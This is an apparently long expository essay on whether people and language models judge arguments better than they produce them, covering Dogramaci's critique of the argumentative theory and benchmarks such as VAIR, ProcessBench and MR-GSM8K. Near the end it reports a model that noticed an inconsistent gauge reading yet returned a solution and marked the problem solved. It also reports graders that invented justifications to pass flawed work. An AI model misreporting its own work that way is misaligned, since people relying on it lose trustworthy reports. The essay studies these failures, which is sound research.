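The argumentative theory is meant to both describe and explain the difference between speakers and listeners. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci accepts that myside bias is real but doubts the explanation. In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), Dogramaci asks how a speaker benefits from making other people believe whatever the speaker already believes.

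Myside bias leads people to produce arguments for what they actually believe. Manipulating others would certainly be useful, but it means making them believe whatever benefits the speaker, which may not be what the speaker believes. Someone who knows where to find food, for example, might do better to keep quiet about it than to convince everyone else.

Dogramaci then considers the possible cases. If both people have the same evidence and disagree, the speaker is as likely as the listener to be the irrational one, so winning the argument brings no general advantage. If the speaker knows of evidence that the listener lacks, sharing it is enough without any bias. If the speaker has better evidence without knowing it, a habit of pressing one's own view might help, but it would do equal harm whenever the speaker's evidence was worse.

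After reading a draft, Mercier suggested that both people should begin by assuming their own beliefs are true, then let objective listeners sort the true from the false. Dogramaci was not persuaded, because this doesn't explain why holding firm is better for reaching the truth than giving some ground as soon as a disagreement appears.

*The Enigma of Reason* gives a fuller defence, based on dividing up the work. In its example, two engineers have to agree on one of two designs for a bridge. Each could research the advantages and drawbacks of both designs, or each could build the case for a favourite and then listen to the other's. The second approach halves the number of arguments each has to find. Mercier and Sperber openly assume that evaluating an argument is easier than finding one, and the reduction in work depends on this.

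Dogramaci grants that this may have some merit, but considers the bridge a special case because engineers have to think of an unusually large number of considerations. The reasons that bear on everyday choices are seldom hard to find. In the card problem, the reason 7 is the right card is not hard to find either, but myside bias stops people from seeing it. He allows that mathematicians might benefit from each pursuing a different conjecture, but doubts that this extends to ordinary reasoning.

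This criticism applies to the evolutionary explanation, not to the experimental results. People could be more critical of arguments they disagree with even if this tendency never gave anyone an advantage.

### How well do people evaluate?

People may be better at evaluating arguments than at producing them and still evaluate them badly. Mercier and Sperber conclude from their review that people are good at judging arguments. They cite, for example, an experiment in which students read arguments for introducing a compulsory final exam. Students whom the exam would affect were much more influenced by strong arguments than by weak ones. But as James Uleman and two colleagues observed in a commentary, researchers in this field decide which arguments are strong by testing them on people beforehand. Such a result therefore shows that people agree with one another about arguments, but not that they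 judge them correctly.

The psychologist Christopher Wolfe made a broader objection in another commentary. He cited studies of college students in which only about 35 per cent could identify the main claims and reasons in an argument, 37 per cent failed to reject arguments with no support, and 32 per cent failed to reject arguments whose reasons did not justify the claim. In one of his own experiments, people agreed more that Paul should walk to the store when they read an absurd reason, that exercise can lead to immortality, than when they read no reason.

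Mercier and Sperber replied that many of the studies their critics cited tested knowledge about arguments, such as the ability to label their parts. People can argue well without being able to diagram an argument, just as they can speak a language fluently without knowing what a verb is. This is a reasonable answer to the 35 per cent figure but a weaker one to the other two, because rejecting an unsupported argument is itself evaluation.

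Wolfe's students did even worse at producing reasons, and 65 per cent wrote essays that gave none for their claim. But judging a short argument and writing an essay are such different tasks that the percentages can't show which ability is stronger. Sun and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing 195 American adults on similar problems for both abilities. The adults graded mathematics solutions about as accurately as they solved problems, and slightly less accurately when flawed reasoning led to a right answer.

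## How can evaluation be tested without testing production again?

A typical test of evaluation gives a model a problem and a solution, then asks whether the solution is correct. A model that is good at such problems can often answer without reading the reasoning, by solving the problem itself and accepting the solution if the two answers match. Sun and colleagues treat this shortcut as the main confound in testing how well models evaluate.

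### How far solve and compare can go

Suppose that a judge uses only this method and solves a problem correctly with probability p. If the judge and the solution are both wrong, their answers coincide with probability q. There are three kinds of solution to consider:

- A sound solution has the right answer, so the judge accepts it whenever its own answer is right, with probability p.
- A solution with a wrong answer gets through only if the judge makes a mistake that leads to the same answer. The judge therefore rejects it with probability 1 − (1 − p)q.
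- A solution with a right answer and bad reasoning, like solution B to the pens problem, gets the same treatment as a sound one. The judge rejects it with probability 1 − p, and only because its own answer is wrong.

With q = 0.2, the results are:

| Chance that the judge solves the problem (p) | Sound solutions accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers with bad reasoning rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
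| 0.80 | 80% | 96% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 99% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.8% | 1% |

As the judge gets better at solving problems, it gets better at accepting sound solutions and rejecting wrong answers, but worse at rejecting right answers with bad reasoning. This is hard to see on ordinary tests because they contain few cases of the last kind. On a test with 50 sound solutions, 45 wrong answers and 5 right answers with bad reasoning, the judge with p = 0.95 would be right 92.3 per cent of the time. A judge that read every step and got 92 per cent of each kind right would score almost the same.

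Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Each gave full marks to between 90.5 and 96.6 per cent of sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4 per cent of solutions with wrong answers. Ordinary tests like these are hard to interpret because a model could score well either by reading the solutions carefully or by solving each problem itself and comparing answers. The models don't rely on comparing answers alone, since even the weakest rejected 25 per cent of solutions with right answers but bad reasoning, far more than its own mistakes would explain.

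*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that judging can depend on knowing the answer. The researchers had models choose the better of two responses, and the models that were better at solving the questions were also better at choosing. When the correct answer was included in the prompt, all the models reached about 95 per cent accuracy, so most of the difference between them had come from how well they could solve the questions.

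### Solutions whose answer and reasoning disagree

One remedy is to test judges on solutions where solving the problem and comparing answers gives the wrong verdict. Sun and colleagues made 1,001 of these by altering problems or sound solutions while keeping the original answer. Their collection, VAIR (for "valid answer, invalid reasoning"), contains four kinds of flaw in roughly equal numbers.

The pens problem can illustrate the first three kinds. If we delete the price from the question, solution A depends on a figure that isn't in the question. If we delete the solution's first step, only "4 × 2 = 8" remains, with no explanation of the 4. If we shuffle the steps, the solution uses the 4 before calculating it. For the fourth kind, Sun and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write circular arguments, which assert the answer in confident academic language without deriving it.

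A small change leaves everything else the same, so if a judge accepts the original and rejects the altered version, the flaw is the likely reason. The reason is less clear for the circular arguments, because the model rewrote the whole solution and a judge might reject it for its pompous style.

Solve and compare also remains partly usable when a premise is deleted, because a judge that tries to solve the altered problem may find that it can't and reject the solution without reading it. Results for these 258 of the 1,001 cases are therefore weaker evidence about evaluation than results for missing or shuffled steps.

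*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* has the same model write a right answer with a wrong rationale and then judge what it wrote. This needs no human labels, but it measures only whether the model agrees with itself. GPT-5's verdicts matched the instructions it had been given earlier no more often than chance. It may have missed the flaws, or it may have failed to write flawed rationales.

Artificial flaws may also differ from the mistakes that models or people make. A judge could be good at noticing deleted steps but often miss a subtle misuse of a theorem. To test for this, researchers need naturally occurring mistakes that someone has already identified.

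### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected such mistakes from twelve open models. The problems came from four public collections, ranging from primary-school arithmetic in GSM8K to olympiad mathematics in Omni-MATH. Another model divided the solutions into steps of comparable size. For each collection, the researchers selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

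People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. Three people checked each solution at first, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three people gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions, leaving 3,400.

Many solutions that reached the right answer contained a wrong step, especially on hard problems. The share was 3.5 per cent in GSM8K, 18.8 per cent in MATH (a collection of competition problems), 32.2 per cent in OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent in Omni-MATH. ProcessBench therefore contains hundreds of naturally occurring counterparts to the VAIR solutions.

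A judge must name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. Its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b is its accuracy on sound ones. A judge that accepts everything has b = 100 per cent but a = 0, so its F1 is 0. Naming the step also makes solve and compare less useful, because a mismatch between two answers doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

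The counts limit how well a judge can score if it accepts every solution with a right answer. In the Omni-MATH part, 259 of the 759 flawed solutions have right answers, so such a judge could be correct on at most the other 500, or 65.9 per cent. If it found the wrong step in all 500 and accepted every sound solution, its F1 would be 79.4. In the GSM8K part, only 7 of the 207 flawed solutions have right answers, so its F1 could reach 98.3. A high score on the easy GSM8K problems is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find flaws in solutions with right answers.

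In 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 82.4 on the Omni-MATH part, so it must have caught some of those flaws. GPT-4o, which was not trained as a reasoning model, scored 53.5, so it may or may not have caught any. Across the four parts, o1-mini averaged 87.9 and GPT-4o averaged 61.9.

Those scores are now out of date. The nine newer models do very well on ordinary sound and wrong solutions, as described above, but that grading task didn't require them to say which step was wrong. Researchers still use ProcessBench to test process reward models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) predicts that the mistake is at the first step whose estimated chance of being valid falls below 0.5. It found that a model trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low, and that detailed human annotation still mattered for this task.

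ProcessBench can't show whether a judge understands the mistake, because the judge may name the right step by luck or object to a part of that step that is correct.

### Explaining what went wrong

In *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a judge has to say whether a solution is correct, find the first wrong step and also explain the mistake. A small model, MetaMath-7B, wrote solutions to 2,999 questions based on GSM8K, and about half of the solutions were correct. Some questions were unchanged, and some required a program. Others gave the final answer and hid one of the original numbers, so the solver had to work backwards.

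The published scores correspond to this formula:

MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × step accuracy + 0.5 × reason accuracy

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the judge's accept-or-reject verdicts match the correct ones. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance, including those of a judge that accepts everything. Step accuracy is the share of flawed solutions where the judge finds the first wrong step. Reason accuracy is the share where it also explains the mistake correctly.

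In the 2024 results, the verdicts were much better than the explanations:

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | First wrong step found | Mistake also explained | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 50.5 |
| o1-preview | 96.8% | 68.3% | 65.7% | 70.7 |

Newer models reject nearly all wrong answers to problems of this difficulty, so the verdicts alone would probably no longer distinguish them, though the other two parts might.

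A model may get a low MR-Score even if it can recognise bad reasoning. Several models specialised in mathematics scored close to zero, partly because they kept answering the question when told to mark a solution. Zeng and colleagues also didn't design the test to exclude production. They argue that marking a solution uses the same basic skills as solving the problem, plus a comparison between lines of reasoning. If they are right, weak production could partly explain a low score.

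Zeng later led a broader test, *MR-Ben*, with 5,975 questions in subjects including physics, chemistry, logic and programming. Judges again have to locate and analyse mistakes in automatically generated reasoning. In the 2024 paper, OpenAI's o1 models did well and many other leading models were far behind. The test still favours subjects where reasoning divides into steps. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in the *MR-GSM8K* preprint that the method may not suit humanities essays, which are hard to mark step by step.

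For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had specialists identify or check flaws in solutions to problems in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. The researchers scored models separately on detecting that a solution was flawed and on naming the same flaw as the expert. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at detecting flawed solutions, but much worse at naming the flaws. A correct rejection is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the flaw.

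Most of the flawed solutions in *FindTheFlaws* reach a wrong conclusion, so a judge can still detect them by solving the problem and comparing answers. One set of programming tasks avoids this by using arguments that are right about whether a program works but give bad reasons. Human programmers named the same flaw as the reference annotation in 26.4 per cent of these, compared with 59.6 per cent when the argument reached the wrong verdict. Part of this gap may arise because flaws are harder to see behind a right conclusion, or because people disagree about which flaw matters.

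A Claude model decided whether each explanation in *FindTheFlaws* matched the expert's, and it may favour certain ways of describing a mistake.

### Failures on problems the model can solve

All these designs change what the judge sees or has to report. Another approach keeps an ordinary judging task but looks only at problems that the model has solved. The conditional failure rate is the probability that a model misjudges a problem it has solved, written P(j = 0 | s = 1), where s = 1 means that the model solved the problem and j = 0 means that its judgement was wrong.

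The conditional failure rate can reveal failures that the production-evaluation gap does not show. Suppose a model solves 80 problems out of 100 and also gives 80 correct verdicts, so the gap is zero. If all 20 wrong verdicts concern problems it solved, the conditional failure rate is 20 / 80, or 25 per cent. Sun, Yu and colleagues found rates between 14.9 and 35.2 per cent for the models they tested in 2025.

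Some of these failures may occur because the model solved the problem by luck. For a small DeepSeek model, the failure rate was 15.3 per cent on MATH but 47.2 per cent on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A model can be counted as solving a multiple-choice question by guessing the answer, and then have no better than an even chance of picking the right response from a pair. Having the model attempt each problem several times would help to separate luck from ability.

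The rate also doesn't measure the evaluation of reasoning alone. Sun, Yu and colleagues trace the failures to models solving problems less well while judging than when asked only to solve them, which is a failure of production. When only one response in a pair has the right answer, a model that reliably solved the problem again could choose correctly without reading the steps in either response. So although a high rate shows that a model isn't using an ability it has, a low rate doesn't show that it can judge reasoning. To test that, researchers would have to calculate the same rate on right answers with bad reasoning.

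### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison between production and evaluation should use the same problems for both, because otherwise one set may be harder. Sun and colleagues used the same 861 problems for solving and for their two control tasks, grading sound solutions and grading wrong ones. Because people find a problem easier to grade when they have just solved it, each adult in the study solved and graded different problems. The researchers rotated the problems between tasks so that each task covered the same set overall.

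The results from *MR-GSM8K* show why a test needs sound solutions as well as flawed ones. Microsoft's small model Phi-3 rejected 98.5 per cent of flawed solutions, slightly more than o1-preview, but it accepted only 11.3 per cent of sound ones.

Examples in the prompt can bias a judge toward accepting solutions. When Zeng and colleagues added two correct solutions and one incorrect one as examples, Claude 3 Haiku accepted 99 per cent of correct solutions, up from 70.4 per cent, but its rejection rate for incorrect ones fell from 51.7 to 8.1 per cent. The o1 models changed much less, but a test of any model should check whether the mix of examples is biasing the verdicts.

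Models can also recognise a flawed solution by its style. Sun and colleagues had used Gemini 3 Flash to write their wrong solutions, so they generated 240 new ones that imitated the wording and layout of the originals. Four of the five models they retested still rejected more than 93 per cent. They conclude that style doesn't explain the high detection rates, which is mostly right, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 88.8 per cent of the new solutions, compared with 97.4 per cent in the main test. The smaller sample of problems may explain some of that difference, but style may have helped this model in the main test.

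Leaked data is harder to rule out. A model may have seen a problem and its answer in training, which raises p and makes solve and compare more effective. Sun and colleagues took some of their problems from ProcessBench because it came out in December 2024, after several of their models' training data ended. They found similar results on these and on older problems. But the ProcessBench problems they used came from GSM8K and MATH, which had been public since 2021. Only the model-written solutions and the expert annotations were new. The check therefore makes memorised annotations unlikely, but it can't exclude memorised answers, so new problems would be a better control.

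### Disagreement about what counts as a flaw

People must also agree on a test's correct verdicts, and they agree least where evaluation is hardest. Among the solutions Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9 per cent of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 47.8 per cent of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Discarding solutions without enough agreement makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes some of the cases that would test a judge most.

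The expert annotators for ProcessBench hesitated when they didn't know how to approach a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions and told them to check every step. The test therefore compares models' judgments with those of people who had reference solutions, which the models did not.

In medicine, experts may not agree on the answer, let alone the reasoning. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians with internet access examine each of 319 difficult questions. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The researchers excluded these questions from their results because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed.

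Benchmarks also differ on how complete an argument must be. *MR-GSM8K* accepts a step as long as the right answer can still be reached, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as a mistake if it affects the solution's validity. If solution A lost its first step, leaving only "4 × 2 = 8", it could pass by the first standard and fail by the second.

This matters for VAIR, where about half the cases have a missing or shuffled step. Adults given the same grading instructions as the models were close to chance at rejecting solutions with a missing step. In one case with shuffled steps, GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" but gave full marks. That verdict was wrong by the standard of the instructions, which included an example of a shuffled solution receiving 1 out of 3. But the order of the premises doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them, so a reader could reasonably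 regard a shuffled solution as a valid argument presented badly. Sun and colleagues report accuracy separately for each kind of flaw, so anyone who takes that view can leave the shuffled solutions out.

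## When the answer is right and the reasoning wrong, do models notice?

Reasoning models often give full marks to a flawed solution if its answer is right, although the best recent ones do so much less often than OpenAI's o1 from 2024. The main evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who had nine reasoning models and 195 people grade VAIR solutions, which combine a right answer with flawed reasoning. Most of the models failed on many of these solutions, but how badly depends partly on how strictly one thinks a solution should be marked.

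### Results for nine models

Of the 1,001 VAIR solutions, 258 rely on a premise missing from the question, 228 lack a step, 259 have their steps in random order and 256 use circular reasoning. The models also graded two control sets, one of sound solutions and one of solutions with wrong answers. The prompt contained six examples graded from 0 to 3 and an instruction to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning.

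All nine models solved at least 94.7 per cent of the problems and did well on both controls. On the VAIR solutions, the results varied widely:

| Model | VAIR solutions given full marks | VAIR solutions marked down |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% | 83.4% |

The other four models, including GPT 6 Astra, scored between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The production-evaluation gap was about 73 percentage points for o1 and between 11 and 17 points for Claude Fable 5.

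When a model marked a VAIR solution down, it usually gave a 0 or a 1. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave many 2s, the grade for minor errors, and it did so for about a fifth of the solutions.

The models rejected nearly all the solutions with wrong answers and fewer of the VAIR solutions, but this gap may partly reflect the different flaws in the two sets. The wrong solutions could contain any error, such as a slip in arithmetic, which may be easier to notice than a missing step regardless of the final answer. Sun and colleagues therefore took VAIR solutions that four open models had accepted and changed only the final answer. Each model then rejected at least half of the solutions it had accepted. The right answer had clearly helped these solutions pass, though a model could reject the changed version for its wrong answer without noticing the original flaw.

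### Which flaws the models missed

The nine models recognised most of the circular arguments. Many models struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were ahead of the others, especially on missing premises and shuffled steps. The models also did worse on solutions to the harder competition problems from MATH, which make up just over half of the collection, than on solutions to primary-school problems from GSM8K.

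Sun and colleagues give exact figures by flaw for three open models, which they tested with a shorter and stricter prompt. It allowed only the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", and it required "incorrect" for any solution with logical gaps, invalid steps or invented premises, even if the final answer was right. The models rejected these shares of the VAIR solutions:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
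|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

One problem asks how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if he stopped first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. A solution with a missing step subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the answer as 25 miles without subtracting the last 15. DeepSeek R1's evaluation pointed out that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, but it credited the student with using the figure "internally" and gave full marks.

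In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) found the same weakness in four open models with up to 26 billion parameters. When asked whether the answer followed, the models accepted between 78 and 99 per cent of solutions from which Madiraju had deleted a required step. One model called almost everything valid, so its result is weak evidence about missing steps in particular. The largest model was more selective, and rejected 29.3 per cent of solutions containing an invented fact but only 4.7 per cent of those with a deleted step.

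Madiraju suggests that an invented fact is visible on the page, whereas noticing a missing step requires the judge to reconstruct the derivation. Skill at producing reasoning could then make missing steps harder to notice, because a model that fills a gap easily may do so without noticing it. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a similar case in formal logic, where a solution drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A program that checks formal proofs rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it.

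Models may fail to notice shuffled steps because they hardly need the order to find the answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of models' own chains of thought and had the models state the answer immediately. On AIME competition problems, all three models' accuracy stayed within about one point of its original level. Order mattered more in programming, where one model lost almost 10 points. If a model reads a mathematics solution mainly for what it implies about the answer, a shuffled version is nearly as useful as the original.

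A missing premise is a different kind of flaw. The solution uses a figure that the question never gave, but the answer still follows from the figures used, so the argument is logically valid. Another of Madiraju's experiments suggests why a model might accept such a solution. He added an unsupported statement to word problems that lacked the information needed for an answer. When the statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it could not determine the total in dollars because the problem contained no financial information. When the statement was that Jones sold each item for 3 dollars, it multiplied by 3 and gave an answer. A usable statement made the four models 8 to 30 points less likely to report that the problem was unanswerable.

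As Madiraju notes, accepting what a questioner says is normal in conversation, and nobody had told these models to reject new premises. That explanation doesn't apply to Sun and colleagues' graders, because their prompt instructed them to give a 0 to any solution that invented a premise, and it included an example.

### Process reward models

Process reward models learn to score each step, so they might be expected to do better. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that reads a whole solution and assigns a probability to each of the four grades. For the two process reward models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, a solution failed if any step scored below 0.5. The third wrote out a verdict.

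The four models accepted between 79.3 and 89.8 per cent of sound solutions and rejected between 69.5 and 93.8 per cent of those with wrong answers. On VAIR they scored only 41.6 to 67.8 per cent. Like the reasoning models, they often failed to notice a missing step, rejecting only 18 to 49 per cent of the solutions that had one, compared with 74 to 91 per cent of the circular arguments.

The smaller Qwen model had the best VAIR score, but it also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions, so some of its success came from rejecting solutions more readily in general. A stricter threshold would probably not help, because the lowest step score on the VAIR solutions it wrongly passed averaged above 0.8, similar to the average on sound solutions.

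Models may miss the flawed reasoning partly because each step in a VAIR solution can look fine by itself. In solution A to the pens problem, for example, "4 × 2 = 8" is correct arithmetic even when read without the first step. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models give too little weight to what comes before a step, and that automatically generated training labels add a bias towards steps that lead to right answers.

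### How people did on the same task

The 195 people in the study were American adults with at least a secondary education and a median age of 38. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each kind, using the same rubric and examples as the models. Half solved first and half graded first. They received $10 plus 10 cents for each correct item. They could use a calculator but not AI.

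People solved 80.8 per cent of the problems, accepted 83.1 per cent of the sound solutions and rejected 80.3 per cent of those with wrong answers. They judged 74.5 per cent of the VAIR solutions correctly, a production-evaluation gap of 6.3 points. This was significantly worse than on either control, so people too find flawed reasoning harder to catch when the answer is right, and they were close to chance when the flaw was a missing step.

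People scored 74.5 per cent, higher than most of the nine models, though not Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5. But people graded only 60 of the VAIR solutions, all based on the easier GSM8K problems, while the models graded the full set. The models would presumably have scored higher on those 60 alone.

A grader can also get a high VAIR score by marking harshly or carelessly. Someone who picked one of the four grades at random would reject 75 per cent of flawed solutions, slightly more than the people in the study did. Random grading would also mark down 75 per cent of the sound solutions, and people marked down only 16.9 per cent, so they were not guessing. But no reasoning model marked down more than 9.5 per cent. One way to allow for this is to subtract the rate of rejecting sound solutions from the rate of rejecting flawed ones. This gives about 58 points for people, at most 48 for GPT-5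 and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5. People still score higher than GPT-5, but Claude Fable 5's lead over them is larger than the raw scores suggest.

The size of the gap between solving and grading is even less suitable for ranking evaluators. People solved fewer problems than the models did, so their grading had less room to be worse than their solving. Claude Fable 5 was better than the human sample at both, yet its gap was larger because its solving was nearly perfect. The human results do show that a person can grade these solutions almost as well as they solve the problems, while most of the models graded far worse than they solved.

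Sun and colleagues also compared the effort that went into grading and solving. People spent less time grading than solving, and the least time grading sound solutions. The models wrote longer chains of thought when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models found the grading difficult. The chains may also have been longer because the models solved the problems themselves before checking the student's steps.

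### What the models wrote while grading

To find out, Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the chains of thought. It first decided how the grader had worked:

- In independent solving, the grader uses the solve-and-compare method.
- In step tracing, it goes through the solution line by line.

It then classified how the grader dealt with the flaw:

- In blind endorsement, the grader misses the flaw completely.
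- In forced rationalisation, it notices something odd but invents a reason to excuse it.
- In strict rejection, it identifies the flaw and takes off marks.

DeepSeek R1's treatment of Henry's bike trip counted as step tracing with forced rationalisation. So did GPT 6 Astra's response to a circular solution to a problem in which Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra wrote that the student's explanation was equivalent to t + 2t = 60, where t is the number of trucks, solved it to get 20, and gave full marks. It dismissed the invented principles as a matter of style.

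The student never wrote that equation. GPT 6 Astra supplied it, much as the clever reader of the pens problem supplied a justification for solution B. Still, the model's verdict has some basis, because the student does point out that 20, doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60, which amounts to checking that the answer fits. But the solution doesn't show how to find 20.

Independent solving was more common on VAIR solutions and solutions with wrong answers than on sound solutions. When the answer is wrong, comparing answers leads to the right verdict. Perhaps models solve the problem themselves when a solution is hard to follow. Blind endorsement and forced rationalisation were also frequent on VAIR solutions, but rationalisation largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues call this pattern answer confirmation bias, in which a grader accepts flawed reasoning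 because the final answer is right.

These classifications are rough. Sun and colleagues labelled 100 chains by hand and agreed with Claude Haiku 5.5 on 73 per cent of the working methods and 75 per cent of the treatments of the flaw, or 74 per cent overall. Because there were only two working methods, random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 51 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 also chose independent solving more often than the human labellers did. They labelled 18 of its 47 independent-solving chains as step tracing, so the analysis probably overstates how often models solve and compare.

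The instructions may have contributed to this. They defined independent solving as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so the suspected failure was part of the label's definition. For the closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 also saw only a summary of the chain of thought, and even a full chain may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they then examined the models' internal activity.

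Models can also notice a flaw while solving a problem and still carry on. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes tests with a beam resting on a bed that can push but not pull, where a gauge reading contradicted the beam's calculated behaviour. GPT-6-Astra reported that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out that the reading was inconsistent, then returned a solution and marked the problem as solved. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the same reading but drew the opposite conclusion from it.

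### Bias, or a different standard?

A grader who passes Henry's solution may think that a student can leave out 40 − 15 = 25. Human experts use different standards for skipped steps. Under the instructions for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by models and judged by people, a correct proof can skip a step that follows without much reasoning, but not heavy algebra. Henry's solution would pass by that standard. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) is stricter and counts a solution as flawed if it omits essential steps or calculations and jumps to the answer.

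Sun and colleagues' rubric is somewhat unclear about how to score missing steps. It lists "logical leaps" among the significant errors that earn a 1, but none of its six examples loses marks for a missing step. One example leaves out its last subtraction, but is marked down only for invented premises. The rubric also defines a 3 as answering all parts of the question accurately and completely, which could describe a bare right answer. People using the same rubric were near chance on these solutions. Madiraju similarly considers it defensible to pass a solution with a deleted step when the question is only whether the answer follows and a reader can infer the step.

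Passing shuffled solutions is harder to excuse, because one of the examples gives such a solution a score of 1. Qwen3-235B also accepted 62.5 per cent of the solutions with a missing step, even though the strict prompt for the open models ruled out logical gaps. It is unclear, however, whether skipping an easy subtraction counts as a gap.

If the three open models' rates hold across all 1,001 solutions, missing or shuffled steps account for 77 to 80 per cent of their failures. Excluding both kinds of solution would raise GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from about 57 to 81 per cent, Qwen3-4B's from 46 to 76 and Qwen3-235B's from 66 to 87. A large part of the measured gap therefore depends on accepting the study's standard for how a solution should be written.

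Most of the remaining failures are missing premises, which even a lenient standard can't excuse. For example, if a problem asks only how many classmates are catching up on homework, a solution that starts from a class of 24 has made up that number. The three open models passed between 27 and 37 per cent of such solutions, even though their prompt told them to reject invented premises. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and model grading of university-level proofs, also argues that the difference goes beyond strictness. Its model judges gave credit for coherent but irrelevant mathematics and for invented proofs of impossible theorems.

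## What happens inside a model that accepts a bad argument?

A model that accepts a bad argument may have missed the flaw, or registered it and accepted the argument anyway. Because the chain of thought can't reliably show which, researchers also look at the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. The VAIR experiments by Sun and colleagues show that models accept flawed solutions partly because the final answer is right. The experiments also suggest that models often register shuffled steps in solutions they accept, but there is little sign that they register missing premises.

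### Probes and patches

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to calculate new activations. Part of this calculation, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The activations at the last layer determine the probability of each possible next token.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the text from a model's activations. To look for information about the quality of reasoning, researchers run the model on many solutions already labelled sound or flawed and record the activations at a chosen token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

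P(sound) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0. If solution A to the pens problem produced the activations 1.5 and 0.5, z would be 2.5 and the probe would give solution A a 92 per cent chance of being sound. If solution B produced 0.2 and 1.4, z would be −1 and solution B would get a 27 per cent chance of being sound.

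If a probe does well on new solutions, the activations contain information related to the labels, but the model may not use it. The information may also be present when a probe does badly, encoded in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a model's output. A researcher runs the model on one text and saves some of its activations, then runs it on a second text twice, once normally and once with the saved activations in place of the original ones. If the two outputs differ, those activations influence the output. With solution B, for example, the researcher could save the activations from a version ending in 9 and insert them at the answer while the model reads the version ending in 8. The model would then continue largely as if it had read a 9, although the text still contains an 8.

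### A probe that fails when the model does

Sun and colleagues examined GPT-oss-20B and three Qwen3 models, all of which anyone can download and inspect. Each model judged solutions "correct" or "incorrect", and the researchers recorded its activations at the last token of the solution, just before it began its evaluation. They sorted the solutions into three groups:

- Group A contains sound solutions that the model accepted.
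- Group B contains VAIR solutions that the model accepted, so these are the ones that fooled it.
- Group C contains VAIR solutions that the model rejected.

The first probe was trained on groups A and C. On new solutions from those groups, its accuracy was about 89 per cent at GPT-oss-20B's best layer. On group B, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent, so it classified most of these flawed solutions as sound. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of flawed reasoning.

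The same results could also mean that the probe learned to predict the model's coming verdict, which always matched the true label in groups A and C. Such a probe would have to fail on group B, where the model accepted everything. When Sun and colleagues retrained the probe on random labels, its accuracy fell to chance. This confirms that the original probe had found a real pattern, but the pattern could be either soundness or the verdict.

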